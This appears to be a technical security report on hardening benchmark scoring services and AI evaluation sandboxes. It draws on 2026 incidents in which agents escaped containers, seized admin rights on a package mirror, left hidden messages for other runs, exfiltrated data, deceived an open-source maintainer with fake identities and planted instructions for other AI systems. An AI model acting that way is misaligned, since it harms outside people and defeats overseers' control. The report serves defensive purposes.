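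A gateway helps only if it is turned on, and the default can differ between products on the same platform. Modal's *Proxy Tokens*, as of December 2026, describes a gateway that rejects requests without a valid token. Modal's Endpoints and Servers require a token unless the customer opts out. Its Web Functions product gives a customer's program a web address that is public unless the customer chooses to require a token. An earlier version of the page, *Proxy Auth Tokens* from June 2026, included an example of a function open to any client.

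Modal's statement that unauthenticated access to its Sandboxes is "never the default" may not cover the CyberGym application's public endpoint. The application ran submitted code in a Sandbox, but the endpoint may have been a Web Function that passed the code along. In that case, the endpoint would have allowed unauthenticated access by default. Neither Modal nor OpenAI has said which product the endpoint used.

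An organisation can require authentication centrally instead of leaving the choice to individual users. Modal lets managers block unauthenticated addresses for a whole workspace, so any attempt to deploy one fails. For a research group whose students change often, this is more dependable than a reminder in the setup guide.

### What an address allowlist admits

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses. Firewall rules specify a range of addresses by how many leading bits must match. The rule 0.0.0.0/0 requires none to match, so it admits every address. A /28 rule fixes 28 bits and leaves four free, so it admits 16 addresses. Replacing the open rule with a /28 reduces the number of admitted addresses by a factor of about 268 million.

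IPv6, the newer addressing system, needs its own rule. AWS's *Authorize inbound traffic for your Linux instances* warns against both 0.0.0.0/0 and its IPv6 equivalent, ::/0, and tells operators to admit only specific addresses or ranges. An operator who narrows the IPv4 rule but leaves ::/0 in place still allows traffic from every IPv6 address, and IPv6's 128-bit address space is much larger than IPv4's.

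A narrow allowlist stops most scanning and prevents anyone outside the permitted range from using a stolen password directly. It doesn't stop people inside that range, and it protects only the connections it covers. For example, Modal's inbound allowlist applies to encrypted tunnels but not to unencrypted ones, which accept connections from any address. An operator who opens both kinds could therefore leave a service public even with a correct allowlist.

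### Why an address is weak proof of identity

A /28 range contains 16 IPv4 addresses, but far more than 16 people can share them. *IP Addresses Through 2025* (2026), from ARIN, the North American address registry, estimates that more than 30 billion connected devices share about 3 billion publicly advertised IPv4 addresses, an average of about ten devices per address, or 160 per /28 range.

Individual addresses vary widely around the average. Many internet providers, especially mobile ones, put large numbers of customers behind one address because IPv4 addresses are scarce. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users* that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues examined one day of traffic at the web company Cloudflare in February 2025. After removing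 automated requests, they found that 5% of client addresses sent 55% of the remaining requests. Address sharing would produce this pattern, although the study counted requests, not people. Fayed, who co-authored both works, is a Cloudflare employee, and the company has been harmed by address-based blocking.

An address can also pass from one user to another. *Ebb and Flow*, by Baltra, Song and Heidemann, explains that users come and go and that providers renumber their networks for privacy or maintenance. By the end of a long contest, an allowlisted home address may belong to a stranger, leaving the intended researcher unable to connect.

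Finally, an address identifies only the last machine a request came through. For example, the services that the agents contacted through the CyberGym container would have received only the container's address. An allowlist reduces the number of possible visitors, but the service still has to authenticate each one.

### Checking the sender and the request

Authentication usually requires the sender to present a secret. Modal's clients, for example, include a token's identifier and secret with each request, and requests without them receive an error. This stops a stranger who has only the address. Authentication works best in a gateway, because with a login page inside the application, the application's own code must handle unauthenticated requests, including any that exploit a flaw.

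However, anyone who copies a token can use it, and people often leave tokens where others can find them. Weeks before the July attack, OpenAI's agents found six Hugging Face tokens on the public internet and used them to create a repository. It is not known how long the tokens had been exposed, but an expiry date would have limited how long they worked. An operator can also require a second factor, such as a hardware key, for accounts that people use. Automated programs can't press a button on a hardware key, so their tokens need to expire quickly and have few permissions.

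Authorisation determines what each user is allowed to do. A contestant needs to submit work and read the results, but has no reason to reset the server or see other teams' files. To enforce these limits, the application has to know which contestant sent each request. Modal's Sandbox Connect Tokens carry a label, such as a team's name, which the platform passes to the application in a form that the sender can't forge. The application can then apply different permissions to each team.

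Even a narrow permission can be harmful if it allows a dangerous action. The agents' uploads to Hugging Face passed both authentication and authorisation because they carried real users' tokens, but the files contained the attack. The first file included a reference to material stored outside it, and the machine that opened the file followed that reference.

Input handling is meant to catch this kind of request. The service can refuse files above a certain size, accept only the formats it needs and reject references to anything outside the submission. It should make these checks before unpacking the contents. One flaw in OpenAI's package mirror was that it processed nested data in a package before checking that the requested action was safe.

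Submitted code still has to run in isolation, because these checks can't make it trustworthy. A scoring service for a security benchmark runs programs on files designed to crash them, so a filter that excluded every dangerous file would also exclude the correct answers.

### Limits on time, computing and spending

A legitimate user's faulty program can exhaust a server's resources as thoroughly as an attacker can. To guard against this, git-keeper, a system for grading students' programs, lets teachers limit time and memory. Its example configuration stops a test after 15 seconds, and the student then receives an e-mail about the timeout. rCTF, a platform for capture-the-flag contests, similarly recommends limits on storage and the number of processes.

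Limits on single runs need a quota as well, because a thousand short runs can cost more than one long one. The quota should apply to each credential rather than each IP address, because students in a dormitory may share an address, and one student's runs would then make the others wait. Giotsas and Fayed found that Cloudflare's customers rate-limited shared addresses three times as often as other addresses, even though shared addresses had a lower average share of automated traffic (7% against 13.1%).

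In OpenAI's incident, agents without an effective quota used the package mirror so heavily that it went offline late on 4 July. The outage prompted responders to examine the mirror closely, and they found that agents had gained administrator rights. A quota that quietly slowed the agents down would have kept the mirror running, but it could also have removed the sign that something was wrong. Someone should therefore get an alert when a user repeatedly reaches a quota.

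### Why runs should not share credentials

Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package mirror, by design, so that agents could download software. This is convenient because the operator manages one password and every new container can use it immediately.

The mirror also connected runs that were supposed to be separate. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note there asking others to upload the file. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the credential let them store files as well as download them. By late June, they were using the notes to share ways to get out onto the internet.

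On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights by combining the shared credential with a flaw in how the mirror renewed tokens. Any workload with the credential could have attempted the same attack. Since all of these workloads appeared to the mirror as the same user, the credential alone could not identify the run responsible, and revoking it would have interrupted legitimate work.

OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads when it repaired the mirror in early July, but the agents got out again on 8 July. They also rebuilt their message board, this time writing messages in folder names. On 9 July the mirror issued them anonymous tokens valid for a year. They tried and failed to turn these into administrator rights, which suggests that the repair had closed that route, but on 13 July they gained the same rights through another flaw.

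Separate credentials would probably not have prevented the June attack, because the flaw could presumably have been exploited with any of them, but they would have helped OpenAI identify and cut off the runs involved. Stopping the message board would have required changing authorisation so that no run could write anything another could read. An operator therefore needs both a separate credential and separate storage for each run.

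Token expiry also has limits, because anyone who steals the signing key can keep making new tokens as old ones expire. In the July attack, agents stole the mirror's signing key. Six days later, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found the stolen material in a publicly readable part of the mirror and used it to create a new administrator token, which the mirror accepted. After such a theft, the operator has to replace the signing key.

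Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) had described the general problem before the breach in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, they found that stolen credentials and access that outlasts its purpose amplify threats across every type of access they studied. Their remedies include giving each user the fewest permissions possible, making credentials expire automatically, and looking for unused evaluator accounts. Their report concerns outside evaluators' access to companies' closed models, but all three remedies apply to a scoring service with little change.

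### A university scoring service before and after hardening

Suppose a university group runs a six-week programming contest for twelve teams of four students. Each team uploads code, which the group's service compiles, runs and scores. The group has rented a cloud machine and set up the service in the quickest way that worked. Published instructions can partly lead operators to such a setup. The deployment guide for Codabench, a platform for benchmark competitions, tells operators to open ports in the server's firewall. It also stresses that a public deployment needs an encryption certificate, but encryption protects the connection and doesn't restrict who can use it.

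The figures in the table are illustrative, and a group with heavier workloads would need larger ones.

| Setting | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the service | Public internet | University VPN |
| Permitted addresses | All IPv4 and IPv6 addresses | The VPN's 16 outgoing IPv4 addresses (a /28 range) |
| Team credentials | One key for all 48 students, with no expiry date | One key per team, valid for 14 days |
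| Permissions | Submit code, read all results, reset the server | Submit code, read the team's own results |
| Administrator access | Same key and same port as the teams | Two named accounts with hardware keys, on a separate port |
| Submitted files | Any type and size | One archive of up to 50 megabytes, checked before unpacking |
| Time limit | None | 10 minutes per run |
| Quota | None | 20 runs a day per team, two at once |
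| Spending | No limit | No new runs after $1,000 |
| Shutdown | When someone remembers | Automatic, one week after the contest |

The allowlist blocks almost all of the internet, but it admits all 20,000 of the VPN's account holders. They share the 16 permitted addresses, an average of 1,250 people per address. Team keys reduce the number of people who can use the service to 48. Because the four members of a team share a key, it doesn't show which of them made a submission. If that mattered, for example in a graded course, the group could issue 48 individual keys.

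Administrators use a separate port because their permissions are the most valuable to steal. Tenable's *6.3 Ensure no security groups allow ingress from 0.0.0.0/0*, an audit rule for Amazon's cloud, tells operators to find and remove rules that open administration ports to every address. The group also follows rCTF's advice to keep deliberately vulnerable programs off the server that holds the database and participants' details. The containers that run teams' code should not contain any administrator key. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises operators to assume that untrusted code will use every credential it can reach.

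The quota also makes the cost predictable. Twelve teams with 20 runs of 10 minutes each can use at most 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, of machine time a day. If an hour costs $0.50, the daily maximum is $20 and the whole contest costs no more than $840. The $1,000 cap leaves some room for reruns. Under the old settings, a stranger who kept 100 containers busy all day would have cost the group $1,200 a day. The cap has to stop new runs automatically, because a billing e-mail sent on a Friday night may go unread while the charges continue.

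Suppose one student accidentally publishes a key along with some code. Before hardening, anyone who found the key could run programs on the service, read all twelve teams' results and reset the server. The group could revoke the key only by locking out every team. After hardening, the finder would also need access to the university VPN. Even then, the key would allow 20 runs a day for at most two weeks, at a cost of about $23. The group could revoke it within minutes without interrupting the other eleven teams.

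The final keys expire on the last day of the contest. For one more week, only the administrators can log in, to deal with complaints and copy the results. The machine then shuts down on a date the group chose when it created the service. It shuts down unless someone postpones the date, so a forgotten server still goes offline.

If the group has time for only one change, it should require authentication for the whole service, with a different key for each team. An allowlist alone would leave thousands of people with access, and a quota alone would limit use but leave the service open to everyone. Even with every setting in place, a student can submit hostile code within the team's quota, and what that code can do depends on how well the service isolates it.

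### What the controls cost in openness

Benchmarks are useful partly because outsiders can take part and check the results. Every control makes this harder for someone, though operators can often offset much of the added difficulty.

| Control | Who may lose access | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Private network | People without an account at the host institution | Guest accounts with a sponsor and an end date |
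| Address allowlist | People who travel or whose addresses change | A gateway with a fixed outgoing address |
| Authentication | People who need to remain anonymous | Pseudonyms, or tokens that don't identify the holder |
| Authorisation | Researchers who want to study other entries | Publication of entries after a security check |
| Input handling | Entrants with large or unusual submissions | Published limits and exceptions on request |
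| Quotas and expiry | Teams with expensive methods, and late reviewers | Larger quotas and extensions on request |

Anonymous leaderboard entries are the easiest of the hard cases to handle, because most anonymous entrants want to hide their names from the public, not the organiser. A company may want to test an unreleased model without announcing it. The organiser can issue an ordinary key, keep the entrant's name private and publish the score under a pseudonym. The controls work as before, but the organiser has to protect a confidential list of entrants.

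Some entrants may not trust the organiser with their names. With Privacy Pass, an issuer checks a person once, then supplies tokens that it can later recognise as valid but can't connect to that person. Cloudflare's *Authentication*, a guide to the company's privacy proxy, rates the privacy of these tokens as high and that of ordinary shared keys as lower. A contest could give each approved entrant 20 tokens a day, which would enforce a quota without recording who used which token. However, the organiser could no longer trace a malicious submission. With only twelve entrants, the time of a submission might still reveal who sent it.

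Giving peer reviewers access can compromise their anonymity. Authors often offer reviewers a live demonstration, and if the authors run the server, its logs may reveal a reviewer's employer. Asking for an address to put on an allowlist would reveal it even sooner. To avoid this, the authors can create several keys with small quotas that expire when reviews are due, and the conference can distribute them without telling the authors who has which. The conference also has to provide a gateway, so that the authors' logs show only the gateway's address. If a small workshop lacks the staff for this, its authors could instead supply a container image that reviewers run on their own machines, provided the software is small enough.

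Researchers without an institutional account are the hardest to accommodate, since the university in the example used its VPN to exclude nearly everyone else. An allowlist of home IP addresses is a poor substitute. Privacy International's *Are IP addresses personal data?* explains that a home address may change unless the customer arranges a fixed one, for which providers typically charge. Giotsas and Fayed also show that address sharing is most intense in parts of Africa and Asia, where providers have few addresses for their users. Rules based on addresses therefore tend to exclude people who already have the least access to computing.

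Open registration by e-mail would let in these researchers, along with anyone else who can fill in a form, including AI agents. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents requested access to two restricted benchmark datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI does not report whether anyone approved the requests. An operator could instead ask for a sponsor or a short conversation, then issue a personal key with a small quota that grows as the researcher uses it responsibly. This takes staff time and favours people who already know someone in the field.

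Researchers whom the operator can't check in this way can still download a published benchmark and run it themselves. They lose the official score and the free computing power, which matters most for large benchmarks such as CyberGym. A small public quota on tasks that need no submitted code would let these researchers take part without letting strangers run programs on the operator's machines.

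## Isolating submitted code and closing routes out

An authorised user can still submit harmful code. A student in the university contest might do so on purpose, or unknowingly by including a public package that someone has tampered with or uploading a program that an AI agent wrote. The service can't reliably recognise such code in advance, so it has to run every submission where the code can do little damage.

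The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a protocol for choosing that place. The protocol, described in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, treats tooling, host and network isolation separately. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model may use and whether it can run code at all. Host isolation keeps code from getting into the machine that runs the sandbox, and network isolation controls which other systems the code can contact. A scoring service exists to run code, so it can't restrict tooling much and depends on host and network isolation.

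Strong host isolation does not make up for weak network isolation. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The agents did not need to break into the host, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container shares its host's kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. When a program in a container opens a file, it sends a request to that kernel. The kernel normally hides everything outside the container, but a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape, and the program may then control the host and every other container on it.

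On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment escaped a container in this way. OpenAI reports that they used a recently published Linux kernel flaw that was still present on the host machine. They took full control of that machine, moved on to others and gained administrator access to the whole cluster. Operators who rely on containers therefore need to install kernel fixes quickly.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on simulated hardware. Code that takes over this kernel controls only the virtual machine. To reach the host, it also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. A hypervisor usually accepts far fewer kinds of request than a kernel does, so an attacker has fewer ways to attack it. But researchers still find flaws in hypervisors, so a virtual machine makes escape harder but not impossible.

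Operators often put containers inside virtual machines. OpenAI did this, and on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The harm from such an escape depends on what else is in the virtual machine. If each run has a separate virtual machine, the agent gains little beyond its own files, but if fifty runs share one, it gains access to all fifty.

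The extra kernel costs time and memory. A micro-VM reduces the cost by leaving out most of the simulated hardware.

| | Container | Micro-VM | Full virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Shared with the host | Its own | Its own |
| Typical start-up time | Under a second | About a second or less | Several seconds to a minute |
| Extra memory | Very little | A modest amount | Often hundreds of megabytes |
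| Compatibility | Programs that work with the host's kernel | Most Linux programs, but few hardware devices | Most operating systems, including Windows |

Start-up time matters mainly when runs are short. If a full virtual machine adds 10 seconds to each start, running CyberGym's 1,507 tasks once would take about 4 extra hours of machine time, or two and a half minutes if 100 tasks run at once. But a scoring server may start a new environment for every file an agent submits. At 50 files per task, the total would be 209 hours. A micro-VM that starts in one second would reduce this to 21 hours.

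The university contest's twelve teams can submit at most 240 runs a day, so a 10-second delay per run adds at most 40 minutes of machine time a day, which costs only about 33 cents at the contest's hourly price.

Compatibility can be a bigger obstacle than speed. A rented cloud machine is usually a virtual machine already, and some types don't let the customer run another one inside it. Giving a virtual machine access to a graphics processor also takes extra work. Some operators instead use a program such as Google's gVisor, which handles most of a container's requests itself, so that few reach the host's kernel. gVisor slows down software that makes many requests, and it doesn't support every request, so some software fails.

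Some tests need virtual machines. ExploitGym, for example, includes tasks in which the agent attacks the Linux kernel. An ordinary container relies on the host's kernel to isolate the agent, so a successful attack could give the agent access to the host.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) toolkit has separate add-ons for Docker containers, larger groups of containers, and virtual machines for high-risk evaluations. AISI also built SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers and runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine. Evaluators who test a model's hacking ability with the misuse filters off have reason to do the same, because the model may attack the container even if the task doesn't ask it to.

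### Refusing outbound connections by default

The safest starting rule for network access is to refuse every outbound connection except those to destinations a task needs. Blocking only known bad destinations fails because almost any computer can serve as a relay. For example, nobody would have listed a customer's CyberGym container as a dangerous address before July 2026.

In the university contest, the list of permitted destinations can be empty because a team's program never needs to open a connection. The service copies the team's archive into the virtual machine, waits for the program to finish and reads the results from an output file.

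The rule has to cover internal addresses too, because blocking only the internet would leave submitted code free to attack the operator's own databases and administration pages. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert that something in its research environment was probing other machines for open ports, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation.

When a task needs a destination, the operator should permit a named service rather than an address, because many unrelated websites can share one address. The operator must also decide what requests the code may send there. OpenAI's research environment had a web cache that let some workloads view internet content. On 26 May, agents used the cache to send data to Hugging Face as well as read from it. They set up a small relay program on the site's hosting service, and five minutes later they used the relay to send a search request to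 Google. If a permitted website runs its users' programs, access to that site can therefore give code access to the whole internet.

Operators should enforce the outbound rule at the sandbox and again in the surrounding network. Controls at the sandbox can identify which run is making a request and apply different rules to different tasks. However, they often run on the same machine as the submitted code, which can switch them off if it takes over the machine. A firewall or gateway elsewhere in the network still works then, provided the machine can't reconfigure it.

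OpenAI's second layer partly worked. After the second agent took over its virtual machine on 9 July, the company's network controls blocked the agent's attempt to connect to the internet. The agent then got out through the package mirror.

Agents that get past their isolation can also open internal systems to outsiders. OpenAI's agents used the cloud credentials they obtained on 19 July to create public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says this may have exposed a limited part of its container infrastructure.

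### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

A firewall can't detect misuse of a valid credential. Submitted code can read any secret stored in its sandbox, so the dependable protection is to keep secrets outside it.

Cloud credentials are easy to overlook because nobody has to put them on the machine. Many cloud machines can request temporary credentials from an internal address, and so can a program in a sandbox unless the operator blocks that address. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials this way from Hugging Face's workers. One agent running on GPT-5.6 could then read details of the worker and its machine, but the cluster refused its wider requests because the credentials had narrow permissions. A machine that only runs submitted code usually needs no cloud permissions.

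A stolen model key would let a thief use the model at the evaluator's expense. If the key is for a version without misuse filters, the thief could also use that version for real attacks.

Evaluators can keep the key out of the sandbox in two ways. In AISI's Inspect software, the controlling program runs outside the sandbox, calls the model and sends the resulting commands in, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model. If the agent's own software has to run inside, the operator can place a proxy (a server that forwards requests) between the sandbox and the model to add the key to each request. Under the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), outside evaluators who test its models' hacking ability should by default permit only the connection to the model and store the keys outside the environment.

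Each arrangement leaves some risk. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of Inspect's documentation, explains that a model's tools run in the main program, and only the work they hand over runs in the sandbox. A carelessly written tool could therefore run an agent's code in the main program, where the keys may also be held. AISI is also considering whether an agent could attack the main program through what the sandbox sends back.

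A proxy can protect the key and still reveal information about the environment. The AI Security Institute gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent, a sandbox that could reach only internal proxies for language models, and asked it to find out about its surroundings. The agent identified the institute and its operator by name, mapped part of the institute's cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of its research. Some of the clues were domain names in network settings and encryption certificates. These details would help an attacker choose the next target, even though they include no passwords. Operators can reduce such leaks by giving machines and certificates neutral names.

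Some workloads need a credential. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate added recommendations for these workloads to its security manual (ASD, 2026). It advises giving each workload its own short-lived credential and not sharing credentials between testing and production, so that a secret stolen from a test is useless against the live service.

### Indirect routes out

A sandbox with no internet connection may still reach a service that has one. The security company Rapid7 therefore counts package mirrors, proxies and similar services as part of the boundary an operator has to defend. But operators may treat these services as ordinary office software, choosing default settings for convenience and updating them slowly.

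A package mirror usually downloads a package from the internet the first time someone requests it, so it needs outbound access. An agent that can make the mirror contact some other address has a way out. OpenAI's mirror ran Artifactory, a large JFrog product that also manages accounts, issues tokens and runs plug-ins. Each extra function gives an agent something else to attack. Willison (2026) notes that the release notes for one updated version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. The fixes help everyone who uses Artifactory, but it may still have other flaws of this kind.

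A name service, which converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses, is a less obvious route out. When it doesn't have the address for a name, it normally forwards the query to a server run by the name's owner. The query can carry a little data, so information can leave even if the firewall blocks every other connection. Operators can prevent this with a name service that resolves only permitted destinations and forwards no other queries. If a sandbox has no permitted destinations, it doesn't need a name service.

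A shared cache of web pages or files poses the same danger as a mirror if it fetches new material on request. A cache that holds only stored copies doesn't give agents that route out, but agents that can write to it can still leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents did on the mirror.

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the access OpenAI's sandbox had to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some workloads needed packages, which is plausible. In the CyberGym run that Wang and colleagues traced, the agent installed a missing tool before it found the crash. But operators have several ways to supply packages without giving the agent access to a service with a live internet connection.

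| Remedy | Internet access through the package service | Contact between runs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preinstalled packages | None | None | The agent can't add a tool that nobody foresaw |
| Frozen copies on a shared offline server | None | Possible if agents can write to the server | Storage, and packages that become outdated |
| Separate live mirror for each run | Still possible | None through the mirror | Memory and set-up for every run |
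| Separate frozen copy for each run | None | None | Storage, unless runs share a read-only disk |

Preinstalling packages is the simplest remedy, because it removes the service. It suits programming contests, where the organiser can publish a list of available software, better than open-ended agent tests, where AISI observes that evaluators find it hard to predict which tools a model will need. A capable model might then fail only because a tool was missing.

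A frozen copy of many packages gives the agent more choice. The operator downloads the packages on one date, checks them and puts them on a server with no internet connection. Every model then gets the same versions, which also makes results easier to compare. An agent might still break into the server, so the server needs its own outbound restrictions and should hold no valuable credentials.

Giving each run its own mirror stops agents from using the mirror to exchange messages and prevents one run from taking the service offline for the rest. It does not close the route to the internet if each mirror still has live access. It can also take a lot of memory. If each mirror used half a gigabyte, 20,000 simultaneous runs would need 10 terabytes.

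For most agent tests, the best compromise is probably to give every sandbox a read-only disk with a frozen copy of the package repository. Agents can install what they need, but they have no package server to attack and can't leave messages on the disk. If an agent asks for a missing package, the operator can add it to the next version.

### Why layers have to be independent

Two controls protect much better than one only if they don't fail for the same reason. For example, if two controls each fail 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both fail together once in 10,000 cases (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

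If there is also a 0.5% chance of a shared fault that disables both controls, the probability of joint failure becomes 0.005 + (0.995 × 0.0001), or about 0.51%. This is about one case in 196, roughly 51 times as often as without the shared fault. Adding a third control with a 1% failure rate would reduce the total only to 0.50% if the shared fault disabled it too. Keeping two controls but halving the chance of the shared fault would reduce the total to 0.26%.

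Two controls can share a fault as simple as one administrator password that unlocks both. Two firewalls on the same machine may depend on one kernel, and two correctly separated firewalls may get their rules from the same faulty template. Both may also have the same exception, as OpenAI's controls did for the package mirror, so adding another firewall with that exception would not have closed the route.

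The calculation treats failures as random, but agents look for flaws. The flaw in OpenAI's mirror was present for every run that could reach the mirror, and an agent that found a way through could tell the others. Tens of thousands of runs therefore gave the agents many opportunities to find a flaw that would then work repeatedly.

OpenAI argues that with several independent controls, a group of agents has to get past all of them at once. This is true only if the operator is monitoring the controls and repairs each failure before the next. Otherwise, the extra controls only delay the agents, who can work on them one at a time. Agents held administrator rights over the mirror for about nine days before OpenAI shut it down, so they had time to do this.

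### What the laboratories changed after July 2026

OpenAI took its first measures on 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym from running and required every workload in its research container service to use a micro-VM. It initially denied these workloads all outbound access, deleted the service's private links to the web cache, and prevented the creation of new internet-facing load balancers. It also cut off the package mirror and later removed it from the service.

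OpenAI's longer-term plan, parts of which were still in progress when the company published it, keeps the same approach but lets research continue. High-risk or untrusted code has to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster. Other controls are meant to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that workloads can still reach.

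The plan addresses the main weaknesses that the agents exploited, but it leaves one service in a similar position to the old mirror. High-risk workloads are barred from reaching the internet directly or indirectly, but they may use a "cached internet-access service" when a particular workflow needs it. OpenAI mentions live fetching only for other workloads, case by case, which suggests that high-risk ones receive stored copies. If so, the service's security depends on keeping stored copies separate from live fetching, because an agent that got the service to make a live request would have another indirect route out.

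Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the internet from an environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, and broken into real organisations' systems. Internet access had stayed open by mistake, so the models did not have to escape the environment. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

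Anthropic then moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. It was already using its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, and it extended this work by having pre-release models try to escape its virtual machines. It expects outside evaluators to use a hardened sandbox and to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed. Earlier, in a security effort that began in April, it had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and retired some shared internal services. But Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, which its network rules can't protect when they run on someone else's machines.

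Anthropic also wants every prompt to name the systems that are off limits and instruct the model not to use them, rather than claim that the internet is unavailable. This is sensible, because Anthropic's models had been told they had no internet access when they did. But a model may ignore an instruction, so prompts can't replace isolation. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, likewise warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

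AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its August incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most evaluations around the start of October, after tightening internet access with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's sandboxing tools are free, and METR and the US government's AI testing centre have adopted them. Smaller operators can therefore use virtual machines without writing their own isolation software, but they still have to decide which connections to allow.

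## Whether an evaluation should have live internet access

A live connection to the whole internet is the widest outbound access an operator can allow. AISI allowed it as standard in its tests of hacking ability until the summer of 2026, and describes the practice as common in evaluations of the most advanced models. Anthropic ran most of its security tests offline. Whether a test needs the connection depends on what it is meant to measure and how much of the internet the operator can supply another way.

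### The argument from realism

The argument for access is that a security test should measure what a capable attacker could do with the model, and capable attackers use the internet. A test without access would therefore give too low a score, and a developer or government that trusts the score may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. AISI enabled access for this reason, to "reflect what a capable human attacker could do".

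No lawful test can measure everything an attacker could do. A criminal can deceive strangers, log in with stolen passwords and take over a bystander's computer to hide the source of an attack. An evaluator can't let a model do these things to people who haven't agreed to take part. Professional penetration testers work under the same restriction, since their client's permission covers only certain systems. Every lawful test therefore measures an attacker who obeys some rules, and the evaluator has to choose rules that distort the result as little as possible.

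Attackers use the internet for several purposes, and a test sealed off from the internet can support most of them.

| Purpose | Substitute in a sealed test | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading tools | A frozen copy of public software | Tools that nobody copied in |
| Reading manuals and reports of known flaws | Stored web pages | Anything published since |
| Searching for information | A search tool that covers the stored pages | Anything outside the collection |
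| Receiving stolen data | A spare machine inside the simulated network | The work of finding and renting one |
| Deceiving people | Simulated staff, or volunteers | Natural reactions, if a language model plays the staff |

AISI says it gave agents internet access so they could download the tools they needed. A frozen copy of public software would have met most of that need.

Agents also don't need write permission to download files, so an operator can allow downloads while refusing uploads, forms and new accounts. This restriction is difficult to enforce on a live connection, as OpenAI's July incident showed, but stored copies avoid the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a milder incident in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

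Sealed tests plausibly understate the danger, but the size of the effect is unclear. AISI's account of its July incident doesn't compare scores on the same tasks with and without access. An evaluator can compensate for a missing connection by giving the agent more tools, more time or a few hints. Access can also inflate a score, because an agent may find a published solution or reach the flag by attacking something outside the test. Neither success reveals much about its skill at the intended task.

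### AISI's deliberate access

In late July 2026, AISI ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to OpenAI, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the 44 runs with the other five models. At Mythos 5's rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. AISI's runs were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

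In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions where other companies' AI systems might act on them.

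GPT-5.6 Sol acted less aggressively. It reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it registered accounts with outside services. It also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, but OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. OpenAI also says the exercise didn't require either of the unsanctioned actions.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Most of the actions required creating accounts, sending messages or uploading files, so an agent that could only download tools from a stored collection could not have carried them out.

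The strongest remaining argument for live access is that it revealed something new. AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way, and it says it exists to uncover such behaviour. However, the maintainer had not volunteered for the experiment, and researchers have since produced similar behaviour without involving outsiders. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated versions of the exercise, run for AISI, in which Mythos 5 again attacked people outside the task and models from other developers gave similar results.

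Simulations have a weakness as evidence, because a model that treats the people in them as simulated is correct. In the replications, however, Mythos 5 often reached this conclusion for invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. If they are right, evaluators have less need for live internet access to discover such behaviour.

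### Irregular's accidental access

Irregular left evaluation environments connected to the internet by mistake, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reached real organisations from them. Anthropic's investigation is the most useful for judging the risk because it includes both a search of past runs and controlled experiments.

The first of three rounds of searching was a review of 141,006 runs, which Anthropic began on 23 July. Anthropic used AI agents to collect the records of runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and within two days the review had found the first three incidents, spread over six runs. In August, staff preparing records for an outside review by METR found a batch that the agents had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026.

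Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to security. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and selected 9.2 million records (about 2%) for Claude to review. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The company described some of the less severe cases in October.

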